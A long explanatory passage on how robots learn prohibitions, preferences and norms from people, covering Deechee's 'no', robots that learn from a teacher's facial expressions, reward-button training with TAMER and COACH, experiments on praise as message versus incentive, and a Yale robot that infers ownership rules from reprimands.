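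Recordings of real families could help settle the question. If most children are already upset when they hear "no", association may be enough. If the word usually comes first and the upset follows, a program like Deechee's would fail even if it learned from children's experience. The length of the delay would also help, because catching a mood should take less time than working out that the parent will win. In 2019, Förster and colleagues knew of no study that had counted parents' prohibitions, let alone timed them against what parents did with their hands.

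An undated call for doctoral students, the University of Hertfordshire's *Robotic Language Acquisition and Dialogue Systems*, lists the next steps as open topics. It predicts that social reinforcement signals could improve learning dramatically. It also mentions new access to HomeBank, a collection of recordings of speech by and to children. The recordings could show how often parents forbid things, although sound alone would not reveal when they physically hold a child back.

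### Saying "no" and reaching anyway

Deechee could not learn to leave the forbidden boxes alone, because neither talking to it nor pushing its arm could change its list of likes and dislikes. A push only briefly changed the motivation value and the behaviour that went with it, whereas later researchers have treated a push on a robot's arm as evidence of what a person wants. The dots faced away from the robot, and its record of its own state had no entry for whether a box was forbidden. Even a more capable learner would have struggled to find a lasting rule about particular boxes, because the experimenters moved the dots between sessions. So the experiment can show how well a robot learns a word from being forbidden things, but not whether it learns to obey.

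An observer could easily have thought that Deechee was adopting its teachers' rules. Toddlers sometimes say "no" to themselves, which researchers call self-prohibition. When a child does this while reaching for something forbidden, it looks like an early sign that the child is taking over the parent's rule. The coder put 42 of Deechee's utterances in this category, up from none in the rejection experiment, and judged that 30 of them made sense.

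The badly timed prohibitions offer a simpler explanation. The program had stored "no" while Deechee was reaching happily, and it produced the word again the next time Deechee reached happily. The same records that spoiled the robot's refusals could therefore make it seem to have a conscience, although saying "no" had no effect on its arm. In the last two sessions, when nothing was forbidden, the coder still heard 13 self-prohibitions. He accepted all five from the sessions with one teacher and none of the eight from the sessions with the others.

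More recent robots can respond to a "not" in their instructions, though most need special training. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied programs that turn camera images and a spoken or written request into movements. A robot running such a program may hand over the knife when asked for any tool except the knife. One widely used program, π0.5, carried out only 2.6% of such requests correctly in simulation and 12.4% on a real robot. After extra training, it carried out 88% correctly in simulation and 89% on the real robot.

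The training turns an exclusion into a positive instruction. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the researchers specify that the robot may move the hamburger or the fries but not the chips. They then adjust the program so that the negative request has much the same internal effect as a request to move one of the permitted foods. Unlike Deechee, this robot acts on the negative word. But the researchers decide in advance what each exclusion permits, and nothing in the method carries the ban on chips over to the next request.

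## Robots that learn from a person's face what to reach for and what to avoid

Researchers at Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, built a robot that learned what to like from its teacher's facial expressions, unlike Deechee, whose teachers could not change what it liked. The robot's arm reached for objects that had been in view when the teacher smiled and kept away from those in view when the teacher scowled. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on a similar ability for a robot called Leonardo. Both groups took the idea from babies, who begin around their first birthday to use another person's emotional reaction to decide how to treat an unfamiliar object. Psychologists call this social referencing.

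### What babies do with a worried look

*Emotional Eavesdropping* (Repacholi and Meltzoff, 2007) describes the standard experiment. A baby sees a strange toy while its mother makes an expression the researchers have chosen. She doesn't touch the toy or say what to do with it. One-year-olds play with the toy if she looks pleased, but hesitate or touch it less if she looks afraid. A neutral face often has much the same effect as a happy one, so the fearful expression seems to account for most of the difference. The ability appears late in the first year. In an experiment summarised in *Emotional Movement Kinematics Guide Twelve‐Month‐Olds’ Visual, but Not Manual, Exploration*, babies watched videos of actors reacting to objects and could then play with them. Twelve-month-olds avoided an object that had drawn a negative reaction, but ten-month-olds did not.

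The most famous version put twelve-month-olds at the edge of a 30-centimetre drop covered with safety glass. Of those whose mothers looked happy on the far side, 74% crawled across, and none did when their mothers looked afraid. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, urge caution about this result because some 40% of the babies dropped out, most didn't look at their mothers before crossing, and 11 of the 17 in the fear group went over the edge before they turned back. In their own study, 30 babies faced a real drop of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch them. Experienced crawlers and walkers followed their mothers' advice mainly when they could not judge the drop for themselves.

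Psychologists disagree about why a baby avoids a toy that frightens its mother. The baby might understand that she is afraid of the toy and reconsider it. Or her fear might spread to the baby, which then stays away without understanding her reaction. The French robot is close to a working model of the second possibility.

### A robot head that people copied

*Development of First Social Referencing Skills* (Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister, 2014) extended work the three had published in 2010 with the psychologist Kim Bard. Their robot had an arm and a head that could make facial expressions. It had to learn to read faces before it could learn about objects. It learned this from a person who copied its expressions, without anyone labelling faces for it.

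For two to three minutes, the head made facial expressions, each produced by an internal state such as joy or anger, and the person mimicked them. When the robot was in the joy state, it smiled, and the person smiled back a moment later. The program linked what the camera registered to the robot's current state, so that afterward a smile on the person's face could trigger the joy state. Deechee had learned "no" on the same principle, from adults who said what its frowns meant while it was still frowning.

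Then the person showed a happy or angry face together with an object. The face brought up a state in the robot, and the program linked that state to the object's visual features. The learning rule was:

change in weight = rate × feature × (face shown − value predicted)

A weight is the strength of the link between one feature and one emotion. The designers choose the rate. "Feature" is 1 if the feature is in view and 0 if it isn't. "Face shown" is 1 if the person is expressing that emotion and 0 otherwise. "Value predicted" is the sum of the weights for all the features in view. The program therefore learns a lot from a face it did not predict and nothing from a face it predicted perfectly. Psychologists use essentially the same equation to describe how an animal learns that a sound means food.

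Suppose, for example, that the rate is 0.5, the object has a single feature, and both weights start at zero.

| Face shown with the object | Joy weight | Anger weight | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.5 | 0 | Reaches |
| Happy | 0.75 | 0 | Reaches |
| Happy | 0.875 | 0 | Reaches |
| Angry | 0.4375 | 0.5 | Avoids |

On the last line, the joy weight changes by 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.875), or −0.4375, and the anger weight rises by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0), or 0.5. One scowl after three smiles has made anger slightly stronger than joy. The numbers are only an illustration, but the 2010 paper reported a similar reversal in the robot itself, which began to treat an object differently once the person's expression towards it had changed.

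The learning rate determines how easily the robot switches between reaching for an object and avoiding it. At a rate of 0.5, the robot always follows the latest face. Even after a hundred smiles, a single scowl cuts the joy weight to just under 0.5 and raises the anger weight to 0.5. At a rate of 0.1, it would take seven scowls to outweigh the same history of smiles. A low rate protects the robot against misread faces, which remain a practical problem. At 0.5, one smile misread as a scowl could make the robot avoid an object. D'Urso, Boucenna and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching a Robot to Read Faces*, note that people misjudge expressions when they can see only part of a face, and that robots have the same trouble.

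The rule also attaches value to features, not to whole objects. If the program registers a red ball as "red" and "round", one smile at a learning rate of 0.5 gives each feature a joy weight of 0.5. Together they predict joy perfectly, so further smiles at the ball teach the robot nothing. But a red cube that nobody has smiled at now starts with a joy value of 0.5, and the arm might well reach for it. The robot has generalised from the ball's colour, though the person may have smiled because the ball bounces.

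### Bad places and good routes

*Using Emotional Interactions for Visual Navigation Task Learning* describes a related experiment, in which a robot head like this one was connected to a robot that could drive around a room. When the experimenter made an angry face to mark the place where the robot was, the robot very quickly learned to avoid that place. This method did not seem suitable for teaching it to go somewhere. For that, the experimenter had to use facial expressions to judge what the robot was doing, and these served as a training reward, much like praise. The robot then learned which way to move from each place around its goal, but this took longer.

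This is probably because a robot can stay out of a place once it is marked as bad, but to reach a place marked as good, it must also know how to get there from across the room. The arm presumably doesn't have this problem because the object is already in view and within reach. A value learned from a face can therefore change what a robot does only if the robot already has the skill to act on it.

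In the navigation experiment, the teacher was the experimenter. The abstract of the 2014 article mentions a "human partner" but gives neither the number of participants nor a success rate. These experiments show that such a robot can work, but not how well it would work with a range of people who had never met it and whose smiles were harder to recognize.

### Whether the robot needs to know that anyone is there

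Boucenna and his co-authors argue that the robot does all this without representing the person as an agent. The program processes the person's face as a pattern in the camera image that changes along with the robot's own state. No part of the program represents a person who has feelings or is looking at something. Boucenna, Gaussier and Hafemeister (2011) made the same claim in *Development of joint attention and social referencing* about a version that also learned joint attention, the ability to look where someone else is looking.

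According to *Development of first social referencing skills*, the human partner must have some empathy with the robot's head, or at least "resonate" with it. In practice, the person has to be willing to copy the robot's expressions for a few minutes. Nearly all the social understanding in the experiment therefore belongs to the person. Parents behave similarly with babies. In *Learning From and About Others*, Breazeal, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2004) cite Meltzoff's finding that parents constantly copy their babies' movements, sounds and expressions.

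The claim matters because some psychologists treat social referencing as a sign that a baby has begun to understand minds. Breazeal and her co-authors take this view from Baldwin and Moses, who thought the behaviour showed a simple but genuine grasp of other people's mental states. If a robot with no such grasp behaves the same way, the behaviour alone can't prove that a baby has it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that babies lack the understanding.

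Slightly older children are less likely to copy an action that has angered an adult if she can see them. Repacholi and Meltzoff showed 96 eighteen-month-olds how to work three toys. For some of the children, a second adult came in, watched the demonstration and got angry, but only at the person giving it. She then fell silent and put on a neutral face, and the child got the toy. If she stayed in the room, the children copied an average of 1.69 of the three actions and took nearly five seconds to touch the toy. If she left, they copied 2.78 and touched it in less than half a second. In a second experiment with 72 children, she stayed but turned her back on some of them. Those children copied 2.71 actions, compared with 1.67 when she faced them. In both experiments, the children looked no more upset during her outburst than children who had watched a calm exchange, so they had probably not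 just caught her mood.

The robot's rule, applied only to the toy's features, would have kept the arm away whether or not the woman was there. With enough examples, the robot might learn to treat her visible face as another feature, so that the toy and her face together predict trouble but the toy alone does not. But the children made this distinction with toys they had just seen for the first time, and they seem to have kept her anger separate from the toy it concerned.

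### Leonardo and the question of what a frown is about

Leonardo, a robot about two and a half feet tall with its feet fixed to a base, had a more complex design for the same task. *An Embodied Computational Model of Social Referencing* (Thomaz, Berlin and Breazeal, 2005) describes three systems that worked together: one for picking up emotions by imitating faces, one for sharing attention, and one for recording which emotions went with which things.

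Leonardo's emotional learning, like the French robot's, began with a person copying the robot. Breazeal and her co-authors describe a game in which someone imitated Leonardo's expressions for about five minutes while software tracked 22 points on the person's face. Leonardo learned how the person's features corresponded to its own and then imitated the person. What it learned from one person also worked with others, although less reliably around the eyes than around the mouth. The designers had built in a link from expression to emotion, inspired by a study in which making a face seemed to bring on the matching feeling. Psychologists have since had trouble repeating that result in people. When Leonardo copied a scowl, its state turned negative, and it could learn to connect the sight of a scowl with that state. MIT Media Lab's *Leonardo* adds that some tones of voice, such as soothing ones,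 had a fixed emotional meaning from the start and helped the robot learn the same kind of connection.

When an unfamiliar toy appears, Leonardo looks at the toy and then at the person's face to see the reaction. Leonardo is therefore looking at the face when the person frowns, and a program that linked each emotion to whatever the robot was looking at would link the frown to the face instead of the toy. To avoid this error, the attention system tracked where Leonardo was looking, where the person was looking (judged from the direction of the head), and what the exchange was about.

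The designers used a running vote to decide which object a person's expression was about. An object gained votes at every time step when the robot or the person was looking at it, lost some when it was not the current focus, and lost more when one of them was looking at another object. The designers found suitable numbers by trial. For example, suppose an object gains 3 votes per step and loses 1 for each of the two reasons. If the robot and the person both look at a toy for ten steps, it has 30 votes. The robot then turns to the person's frowning face while the person glances at a cup for two steps. The toy drops to 26 votes and the cup has at most 6, so the robot still treats the frown as being about the toy.

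The memory system was designed to then attach the emotion to the toy. A positive tag would lead Leonardo to explore the toy and a negative one to avoid or reject it, and the tag would remain for later encounters. In 2004, the social referencing part was still under development, and the researchers showed their imitation results on an animated version because the physical robot did not yet have its silicone face. The following year, Thomaz and colleagues reported that the robot could demonstrate social referencing similar to that of infants. Their abstract mentions no participant group or success count, so this too is best treated as a demonstration.

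In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) remarked that researchers commonly taught and evaluated the robots they had built. Her own group often avoided this. In one experiment, 18 people taught Leonardo secret rules about which coloured blocks were good or bad, and it learned the rule in 33 of 36 attempts. The robot used whether the teacher moved a block towards it or away from it, and did not use the teacher's face. The group had chosen this cue after watching 36 pairs of people teach each other similar rules without speaking. Those teachers nodded, pointed and shook their heads, but above all they moved the blocks. Several of Deechee's teachers had similarly held a forbidden box out of its reach. If most people show what they want by moving things, a robot that watches only faces will miss much of what they are teaching.

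### Whose preference the robot has

These robots learned more than Deechee did. Their designers linked joy to reaching and anger to avoiding, but let the person determine which objects would bring up either emotion. An object's value could also keep guiding the arm after the person stopped smiling, although this is a weaker achievement than a preference that outlasts approval while the robot is still learning. Getting its likes from someone else does not count against the robot, since children get many of theirs the same way.

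"Preference" is a doubtful word here because the teacher's expression was the only thing that made the object good or bad to the robot. In the French experiment, the object had no quality that mattered to the robot, such as being sharp or fun to hold, so the robot could not disagree with its teacher about it. A baby with crawling experience, by contrast, can see the drop at the edge of a cliff and will refuse to crawl over it even if its mother beckons.

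The robot stores something close to a running average of recent facial reactions. It does not record whose reactions they were, so the average is not a record of any one person's preference. If Anna smiles at a cup and Ben then scowls at it, the rule combines both reactions into one pair of weights, in which Ben's counts for more because it came later. A robot like this could not bring the cup to Anna and keep it away from Ben.

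People also distinguish between expressions about an object and expressions about the person making them. LuxAI's *shared knowledge in human robot interaction* summarises a study in which 193 adults saw a human or a robot display emotions towards objects. Whether they took the emotion as shared knowledge about the object depended on whether the display seemed meant to communicate. Neither the French learning rule nor the published design for Leonardo's memory makes that distinction when assigning a value to an object.

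As Breazeal and her co-authors describe it, Leonardo's tag on the toy recorded a feeling but not who had expressed it. They did insist that a robot must represent a person's states separately from its own, and Leonardo kept separate track of where the person was looking. Leonardo looked for a reaction only when an object was unfamiliar, so it would probably have kept to the first expression it saw, whereas the French robot, at a high enough learning rate, would go with the latest. In the kitchen with the late father's mug, a single smile from a guest could send the French robot's arm towards the mug after weeks of scowls from the owner. Leonardo would go on avoiding the mug even if the owner had decided to use it again.

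## Training by praise and scolding

The French robot learned something about a cup from a person's smile at it. More often, people praise or scold a learner for what it has just done, and many researchers have trained robots with this evaluative feedback. A person watching the robot can supply the reward simply by pressing a button, but designers have to decide in advance what a press means, and teachers often mean something else by it.

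### What people did with a reward button

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick up flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and use one object on another. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action in each state. The teachers could only teach Sophie by dragging a mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then make alone, and all but one succeeded.

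On average, 69.8% of the teachers' messages were positive. Most teachers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so its improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. The researchers offer two explanations. People may have been encouraging Sophie, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from praise. Or they may have given up on scolding because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. In either case, the program used the messages as a measure of how well Sophie was doing, and that measure was biased.

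The teachers also rewarded Sophie in advance. They could click on an object to show what a message was about, and the instructions described these messages as feedback. For eight of the 18 teachers, though, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used. Fifteen teachers praised the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. An empty bowl or tray on the shelf is not the result of any useful step in baking a cake, so they presumably meant "use this next". Q-learning cannot represent such a hint because it credits a reward to what has just happened. If Sophie had just put the eggs back on the shelf, praise for the bowl would have encouraged Sophie to put the eggs back again.

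Many teachers stopped sending messages about objects once they noticed that these messages had no special effect. They sent more messages overall as training went on, although the researchers had expected the number to fall. In the interviews, people said they had realised their feedback was helping. Thomaz and colleagues planned to add a separate mouse button for guidance, similar to the "unemotional" channel Turing wanted for his child machine. A later version that let people suggest actions improved the robot's performance, according to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020).

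### TAMER and COACH

TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats each message as a sample of the teacher's approval. The program learns to predict how much approval each action would get in each situation, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If a teacher praises a robot for turning towards a ball, the predicted approval for that turn rises, and the robot becomes more likely to make it. The program considers only the next response, so it never gives up approval now to get more later. People take a moment to react, so when a robot makes decisions quickly, the program spreads each message over several recent actions. TAMER assumes that an action in a given situation deserves the same response regardless of how well the robot usually behaves.

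MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, rejected that assumption and built a program called COACH. It treats a message as a comment on whether an action was better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning already had a name for this difference, the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner usually does here

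Suppose a dog can reach its bowl by three routes worth 2, 5 and 8 points. The middle route has an advantage of +3 for a dog that always takes the worst route and −3 for a dog that always takes the best one. The advantage is 0 for a dog that always takes the middle route, so a teacher whose feedback followed the advantage would stop praising a habit once the dog had learned it. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after scolding, and silence has no effect.

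To test whether people respond like this, the researchers had online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the green area but wasn't the shortest route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8 if they had a "bad" dog, −18.3 if they had an "alright" dog and −10.8 if they had a "good" dog.

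People clearly responded to the dog's record as well as to the step, but their responses don't match the advantage exactly. An alright dog that behaved as usual should have received about 0. Instead it received the lowest average of the three, although the gap between the alright and good dogs could have been chance. Its teachers seem to have judged it partly by what they wanted from it.

One of the researchers then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer held a game controller with buttons worth +1, +4 and −1, and the robot chose one of five movements about 30 times a second. It learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball or hiding from it, each in less than two minutes. To teach it to go to a cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder,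 and gave the robot +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

With TAMER, the TurtleBot learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also unlearned behaviours. The trainer praised it repeatedly in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer praised it once for this, it moved forward. A single press was less approval than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered its prediction. Under COACH, any praise strengthens a behaviour. However, the trainer knew how COACH worked and used the kinds of feedback it was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show which program would suit an ordinary owner better.

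### Reading faces and asking for a thumbs-up

Pressing buttons is tiring, and people who train TAMER programs give a lot of feedback early on and very little later. Li and colleagues therefore investigated whether a program could learn from the trainer's facial expressions instead, treating a smile as feedback on the learner's behaviour rather than on an object. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 taught a character to play a Mario video game. The researchers told some of them that their expressions would help to train the character, and showed some of them how their character compared with other people's. In fact only their key presses trained it, because software could not read faces accurately enough during a museum visit.

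The researchers then built a program that predicted from the recordings whether a person was giving positive or negative feedback. In a simulation, a game character could learn from these predictions alone. The predictions were more accurate for people who believed their faces mattered, because they exaggerated their expressions. Competition also improved accuracy. The program may be less accurate in a home, where a robot's owner would often frown without intending to teach anything.

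Feedback also depends on who decides when to give it. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people wearing headsets sort crates in a virtual factory, where a humanoid robot carried the crates to and from their workstation. Participants used a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to answer whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Another 23 could open it whenever they liked.

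| | Question appeared automatically | Participant opened the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

The automatic question produced more answers without noticeably more mental effort, but the answers predicted less well how safe people later said they felt. People who were uneasy about the robot still tended to approve when asked. The question may have encouraged this, because it appeared just after the robot had finished a job. The robot also stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so people could reasonably answer that the distance had been "sufficient" even if they disliked it. The robot followed a fixed navigation program and did not learn from the answers. A robot that learned from the automatic answers would have received little feedback in favour of keeping further away.

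Coroiu and colleagues also reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which people trained a robot by giving it feedback. Many were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Developers often trained the robot in simulation before anyone gave it feedback, so people were adjusting a robot that already worked. Only one study measured whether people trusted the robot, and only one measured whether they felt safe with it.

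### Approval as an incentive or as a message

Suppose two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him sweets. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be right, since his parents rewarded it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues use this example in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) to distinguish two ideas of what people are doing when they reward a learner. They might be offering an incentive or sending a message. The researchers defined a learner to suit each idea and examined which one could learn from people's feedback.

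A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as something to collect:

value of an action = feedback now + discount × value of the best action afterwards

The discount is a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much later feedback counts.

An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each:

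new probability of a policy ∝ old probability × probability that a teacher who wanted this policy would give this feedback

Praise for an action makes the policies that include it more probable, and scolding makes them less probable. In each situation, the learner takes the action most likely to be right.

An invented example shows how differently these learners can behave. A dog stands two steps from a house. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and −0.5 for each step back. The discount factor is 0.9, and the game ends when the dog goes in.

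| What the dog does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight home | 1 + 0.9 × 1 | 1.9 |
| Steps forward and back forever | (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) | about 2.9 |

The second calculation adds up an endless series of round trips. Each is worth 0.55 and counts 0.81 times as much as the one before. Walking back and forth is worth more than going home, so a reward-maximising dog never goes in. The owner could prevent this by raising the penalty for stepping back above 0.9 + 0.9² − 1, or 0.71, or by praising the dog only when it enters the house. A dog with less foresight would be easier to train, since with a discount factor below about 0.82 it goes home even with the original penalty. TAMER would send the dog straight in, because the algorithm chooses each action based only on the next response.

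An action-signalling dog given the original feedback goes home. In the program that Ho and colleagues used, +1 multiplies the odds that an action was right by about 7.4, and −0.5 divides them by about 2.7. Suppose the dog starts with no idea whether to go forward or back from the middle. After one +1 for going forward from there and one −0.5 for going back, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of going forward. The praise it could collect by turning round doesn't affect its choice.

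Researchers call the back-and-forth walk a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to its starting point with a net gain. If a fixed pattern of feedback contains a cycle that yields more reward than the behaviour the teacher wants, a reward-maximising learner cannot settle on that behaviour. Engineers can avoid such cycles by giving each place a fixed score and rewarding each move with the discounted new score minus the old one. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that rewards added this way leave the best policies unchanged. Suppose the dog's starting point scores 0, the middle scores 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The first step forward gives a reward of 0.9 and the step back gives −1, so the discounted total for the round trip is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Few dog owners would work this out, and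 the guarantee is for fixed scores, whereas teachers change their responses as a learner improves.

### How people rewarded virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues studied people's feedback with a game played on nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the corner, and the other four tiles were flowerbeds. The dog had to walk four steps along the path to the house without entering the flowerbeds. Ho, Littman and colleagues explained in their first report, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), that they chose dogs because people know them well but are unlikely to think their reasoning is sophisticated. If people expect even a dog to interpret feedback as a message, they probably expect the same of more capable learners.

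In Experiment 1a, 39 online participants saw 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). They also judged which sequences of feedback a dog would accept. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback at all. By their own judgements, 36 of the 39 had rewarded at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. One six-step loop, along part of the path and back through the flowerbeds, earned an average total of +1.20.

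People gave different kinds of feedback. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is roughly what an action-signalling learner needs. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the flowerbeds. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Most of the 16 had understood the task, since 11 of them mentioned the house when the researchers asked what the dog should learn. They may have been teaching the task in stages, starting with "stay on the path". Their feedback showed which places were allowed, so it was more like a norm than a set of directions. It would have been even worse for a reward-maximiser, which could collect praise indefinitely by walking up and down the path.

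The scale mixed treats and shocks, which seem like incentives, with praise and scolding, which seem like messages. Experiment 1b tested them separately. Forty people could use only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and another 40 could use only praise and scolding of different strengths. In the physical group, 36 people gave feedback that contained positive reward cycles, as did 35 in the verbal group, so people apparently used the two kinds of feedback in much the same way.

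A trainer who thought in terms of incentives might still begin with generous rewards and phase them out. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted its progress so that it behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7, then walked the six-step loop on day 8. The loop still earned an average total of +0.67. In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, and the average total was +0.19, too small to distinguish from zero.

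This last result is the weakest part of the case against incentives. Given enough time, people reduced their rewards until the loop was no longer clearly rewarding, as an incentive-minded trainer would want. But they may have had other reasons. A teacher who praises improvement, as COACH assumes, would also praise a behavior less once it became a habit, and so would a bored teacher. The participants also kept giving some praise for correct steps along the path.

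The people in Experiment 2a did not realise that the dog was ignoring them. They rated its responsiveness at 3.45 out of 5 on average, and nobody chose the lowest rating. Teachers make the same mistake with robots. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some studies, the robot learned nothing during the session, but its scripted movements or gaze made people think it was learning, and they changed how they taught it. A teacher's impression that a robot has learned something is therefore poor evidence that it has.

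### The same praise for different learners

Experiment 3 used programs that actually learned. It had three versions with 180 people each, and every participant trained one of six programs for ten simulated days of at most ten steps each. Four of the programs maximised reward. Some of these planned ahead with a map of the garden while others learned by trial and error, and some started with higher estimates than others of the reward for untried actions. The other two programs were action-signalling learners with different initial assumptions about what a teacher might want.

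Simulations had shown that one teaching strategy eventually worked with all six programs. The simulated teacher gave a large reward for reaching the house by the path and punished steps into the flowerbeds or backwards along the path. A person could have succeeded with the same strategy without knowing which kind of learner she was training.

The human teachers got all six programs to keep to the path. But only the action-signalling dogs reliably went into the house, while the reward-maximising ones tended to stay outside and collect more praise. This difference was statistically significant in every version. In Experiment 3a, the dogs made a random move 20% of the time. In 3b they made none, so their behaviour was easier to interpret, but people still failed to train the reward-maximisers properly. The pattern was the same in 3c, where the learner was a muddy four-year-old called Alex who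 had to reach the bathroom by the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet.

Teachers didn't cut rewards for a reward-maximising dog any more than for an action-signalling dog, even though they could watch the reward-maximising dog walk back and forth. In Experiment 3a, they gave slightly more praise to the programs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error, although the planners were better at exploiting praise. In general, the better a program was at maximising reward, the less often its teacher succeeded.

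The same praise from the same teacher can therefore teach robots different things, depending on how they interpret approval. Similar feedback taught one kind of program to go home and another to stay outside. Designers could train teachers to give better incentives, but building learners that suit the way people already teach would probably be easier. In *Social Is Special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argued on theoretical grounds that feedback from another person works best as information about the value of an action. In their view, this is why people use praise and punishment much more than other animals do, since interpreting a message requires some grasp of what the sender intends.

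The action-signalling learner also comes closer to learning a norm, because it represents what the teacher wants and its behaviour doesn't depend on the next reward. If the owner stopped responding, the odds would stay the same and the dog would keep going home. Q-learning would treat the silence as repeated zero rewards and gradually lose the habit. But the dog persists because its designers decided that silence carries no information. They also built in the rule that it does whatever it believes the teacher wants, so it learned what was right from its teacher without learning to care about doing it.

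### Whether the teachers were really sending messages

The experiments are stronger evidence that people are bad at designing incentives than that people are sending messages. Ho and colleagues note that even researchers who understand reinforcement learning often create positive reward cycles by mistake, so a teacher who creates one may still have been trying to offer an incentive. A teacher might also react to each step with approval or annoyance without thinking about how the dog learns.

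Other research on punishment supports the message account more directly. *Punishment*, by Sarin, Ho and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people treated punishment as communication. In one, they expected a punishment that left the offender no worse off but carried a clear message to work as well as one that did leave the offender worse off. In studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he had understood the message. These findings are hard to explain if people think of punishment simply as an incentive. But incentives and messages aren't completely separate. A treat can signal "right" partly because it is pleasant, and hardly anyone would use an electric shock to signal the same thing.

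The evidence on training also comes from a narrow setting. The teachers were adults who trained virtual dogs and one virtual child online, all on the same nine tiles. Nobody trained a physical robot or a real dog or child. The researchers don't know whether parents create reward cycles that their children exploit. They think children and dogs probably interpret feedback as a message, because otherwise people would be completely ineffective at teaching them with it.

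Another possible explanation is that the simulated learners had no wants of their own, whereas a real dog gets tired and may be hungry. In the two-step example, if the effort of each step subtracted a little more than 0.12 from the dog's reward, going straight home would be worth more than walking back and forth. Tiredness could therefore make up for an owner's badly designed rewards, but a robot has no such safeguard unless its designers add one.

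## A robot that learned ownership rules from reprimands

A scolding alone tells a robot only that it did something wrong. But people often give a reason when they object, and that reason can apply to cases nobody has mentioned. Tan and colleagues at Yale University built a program that could use such reasons. In one demonstration, an industrial robot called Baxter was clearing a table and reached for a red block. Tan stopped it by saying "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left all the red blocks, including ones Tan had not claimed, and cleared away everything else.

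The researchers explain the idea with a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" The reprimand contains a claim that the mug is Casey's, a ban on picking it up, and an implied rule that the robot should leave Casey's things alone. Other remarks convey only one of these. "This is my desk" is a claim, "Don't throw this wallet away" is a ban, and "Don't touch dirty things" is a rule. The program stores claims, bans and rules separately because they have different uses. The ban only stops the robot from picking up that mug, while the rule also protects Casey's other belongings, provided the robot can tell which they are.

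### Rules, permissions and owners

One rule in Baxter's program is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", where "any" stands for any person the robot knows about. The conditions come from a fixed vocabulary that includes an object's owner, its colour and the area it is in. Every stored rule is a ban, and the robot treats any action that no rule forbids as allowed.

The program also keeps a list of permissions, each recording that someone has allowed or forbidden a particular action on a particular object. It uses these both as examples to learn from and as exceptions to general rules. For instance, a robot might be allowed to handle all of Blake's possessions except a favourite pencil.

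Finally, the program stores a probability of ownership for each person and object. The probabilities for one object can add up to more than 1, because people sometimes own things together. If nobody has claimed an object, the program estimates its owner by comparing it with claimed objects, using position, colour and how recently each person handled the object. A visitor might similarly assume that things on a desk belong to whoever sits there.

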